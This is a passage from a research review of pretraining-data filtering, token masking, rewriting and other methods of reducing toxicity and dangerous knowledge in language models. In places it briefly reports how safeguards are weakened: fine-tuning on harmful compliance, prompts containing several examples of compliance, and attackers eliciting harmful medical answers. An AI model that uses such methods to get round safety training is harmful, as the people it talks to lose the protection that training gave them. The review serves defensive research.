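The experiment also shows that a classifier with a high test score can still filter poorly. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they tested most of their classifiers on harmful and harmless text written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet itself, following written rules, had the highest F1 score, 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. The small model worked as a filter on its own. But when Sonnet rechecked the documents the small model had flagged, the language model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained with no filter. The researchers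 suspect that the test documents were too different from real web pages.

They did not test how well the protection survives fine-tuning.

### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual words instead of whole documents to remove medical knowledge. They used two methods. In the first, the model reads the words but doesn't learn to predict them, much as in Wang and colleagues' method for toxic text. In the second, a blank marker replaces the words.

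The second way worked better and produced the 1/7,000 figure mentioned earlier. Document filtering hurt the largest model's performance on medical text only as much as cutting its training computation to about 1/30. Undoing the marker version took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing an unlearning method, while undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many.

The researchers labelled individual words using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that people can often describe. Claude identified the medical features, and a word counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. Neighbouring words only had to activate one weakly. The researchers then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million tokens labelled this way.

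When the researchers randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Their remedy is a stricter threshold and more pretraining. Suppose 5% of a corpus is medical, and a strict filter removes 99% of the medical words along with 30% of everything else. The medical share falls to less than 0.1%. The corpus shrinks by a third, but a large enough model may still learn the other subjects from what remains.

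In models with up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering brought the results closer to this ideal but somewhat weakened other abilities. This experiment supports the claim about bad labels only indirectly, because the researchers used their best classifier at stricter settings rather than a deliberately bad one. In a more direct test, they gave every word in a sentence or document the same label. Classifiers trained on these crude labels filtered almost as well as the original.

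Developers who can discard more text and train for longer can therefore replace many careful human labels with cheap, imperfect ones, spending less on annotation and more on computation.

For toxicity, that exchange has a drawback that Rathi and Radford's tests don't measure. A toxicity classifier's mistakes are systematic. If it keeps flagging African American English, a stricter threshold removes even more of it, and a larger model can't learn the dialect from the removed text.

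### Do these results carry over to toxicity?

*Deep Ignorance* raises the main argument against filtering out toxicity, which is that abuse, unlike dangerous science, requires no precise knowledge. Abuse also consists mostly of ordinary words, so no filter removes every example.

The amounts of text differ too. If a filter lowered the toxic share of a corpus the size of Dolma from 4% to 0.4%, as in the earlier example, about 12 billion toxic tokens would remain. That is roughly 40 times as much text as *Deep Ignorance* used in its attempt to restore the missing biology. A model trained on such a corpus would already have learned from a lot of abusive text before anyone fine-tuned it.

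Rathi and Radford found that, after the same refusal training, their token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but refused ordinary requests no more often. They suggest that the filtered model only had to detect unfamiliar words to identify what to refuse. Toxic comments lack this signal because the same words also appear in harmless sentences in the training data.

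Models can also learn harmful behaviour by generalising from safe data. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that models trained only on safe medical text could still learn to answer harmful medical questions, and that attackers could easily elicit those answers. If this happens with medicine, it is even more likely with rudeness.

Few studies have tested these arguments directly. The closest test is in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers took two models with 1.7 billion parameters from the *Safety Pretraining* project, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both, along with versions that had extra defences, on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. On average, the filtered versions were only slightly more resistant to this fine-tuning. They were also much easier to mislead with a prompt containing several examples of compliance.

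That test supports the argument, but it measured compliance with harmful requests, and a model can refuse such requests and still be rude. The test also used only one pair of small models.

*Optimus* (2025) deals with toxicity itself, but in fine-tuning data. It filtered toxic examples out of the conversations used to train chatbots, but the examples the filter missed still made the chatbots toxic. Adding corrective examples, which the paper calls healing data, worked much better than filtering alone.

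None of these studies ran a decisive experiment, which would compare a model pretrained on filtered text with an unfiltered model post-trained to be civil. Researchers would fine-tune both on increasing numbers of toxic comments and record when each became abusive.

### Filtering as one step of several

*Safety Pretraining* uses filtering to decide what to do with each document, not just what to delete. Its developers trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and combined it with a language model to score text from 0 (safe) to 5. They kept text that scored 0 and had a language model rewrite text that scored 1 to 3 to explain the harm. For example, a web page offering a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what had happened and why. They used the most harmful text as the basis for articles with a moral lesson and dialogues in which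 an assistant refuses a request.

The table shows how often models complied with harmful requests as the developers added each part. All the models had received safety training and then further training on maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| All the original text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
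| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens and a search for safe replies | About 8% |

Before the maths training, all the models had complied with almost no harmful requests. A developer who tested them only at that point would have seen little benefit from the changes to pretraining.

The developers added the parts in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each would do alone. Refusals might have helped just as much without the rewriting, which is the part that takes the most computation. By the earlier rule of thumb, writing the project's 100 billion tokens of new text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter as much computation as training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens.

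The paper is also inconsistent about side effects. Its introduction mentions a modest loss of helpfulness from over-refusal, but its test on 300 harmless requests found none.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar pattern on a different subject. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved a model's behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

### What developers do now

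Most recent technical reports that describe toxicity filtering describe a simple method. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models from the institute that built Dolma, starts with 252.6 billion web documents and removes those with banned words in their web addresses, about 1% of the total. *From Data to Device*, by a German team, removes a text if profane words make up too large a share of it. This rule is less likely to remove long documents than C4's, which removed any document containing even one listed word.

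Others use classifiers, and the *Apertus* team published its own so anyone can inspect them. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) follows the same practice for Portuguese models as *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* did for Hindi. The Tucano team moved 2.9 million documents with high toxicity scores (3 billion tokens) into a separate collection for research, which keeps the text available for training detectors or for the methods that need toxic examples.

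Larger developers disclose less. *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions an automated filter for "not safe for work" content and says that more tailored detection of individual harms will follow. Stranisci and Hardmeier point to Google's report on its Gemma models, which says only that the company used rules and classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content. According to *Deep Ignorance*, several leading companies had by August 2025 mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

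### Choosing between the methods

Filtering for toxicity works best as a mild first step, especially for a model with public weights. Longpre and colleagues found that a moderate filter reduced toxic output by about a third with a small loss of ability, and users can't switch that reduction off as they can an output check. The reduction also doesn't depend on post-training, whose effects ordinary fine-tuning can weaken. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote threats and sexual insults after fine-tuning on a general set of instructions, though the original model had not in the same tests.

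A strict filter is harder to justify, because other methods reduce toxicity further and discard less text. In Coalson and colleagues' comparison, for example, penalising selected tokens reduced toxicity far more than filtering did, though it also somewhat reduced general ability. The table compares the main approaches to toxicity. In its last column, only the post-training evidence comes from a test of toxic language. The rest comes from tests of dangerous knowledge or harmful requests, or follows from how the method works.

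| Approach | Cost of an update | Human labels needed | Main side effects | Survival under fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Low to score the corpus again, high to pretrain again | A test set, and sometimes a training sample | Loses harmless text, minority dialects and some ability to recognise abuse | Good for rare knowledge, slight for harmful requests |
| Rewriting | Higher than filtering, plus pretraining again | A test set and a few examples | Can change meanings and make arguments too agreeable | Helped models withstand training on maths, but untested alone against deliberate attack |
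| Labelled pretraining | About the same as filtering | About the same as filtering | The model can still write abuse if someone chooses the toxic label | Warning tokens and a search withstood training on maths |
| Post-training | Low, with no new pretraining | Often reuses old labels, but new replies need checking | Evasive answers and refusals of harmless requests | Often poor, even when the new data is harmless |
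| Output control | Lowest, often a new policy or a few new examples | A small set for each new kind of abuse, and a test set | Slower replies, extra computation and false alarms | A separate check still works, but anyone with the weights can leave it out |
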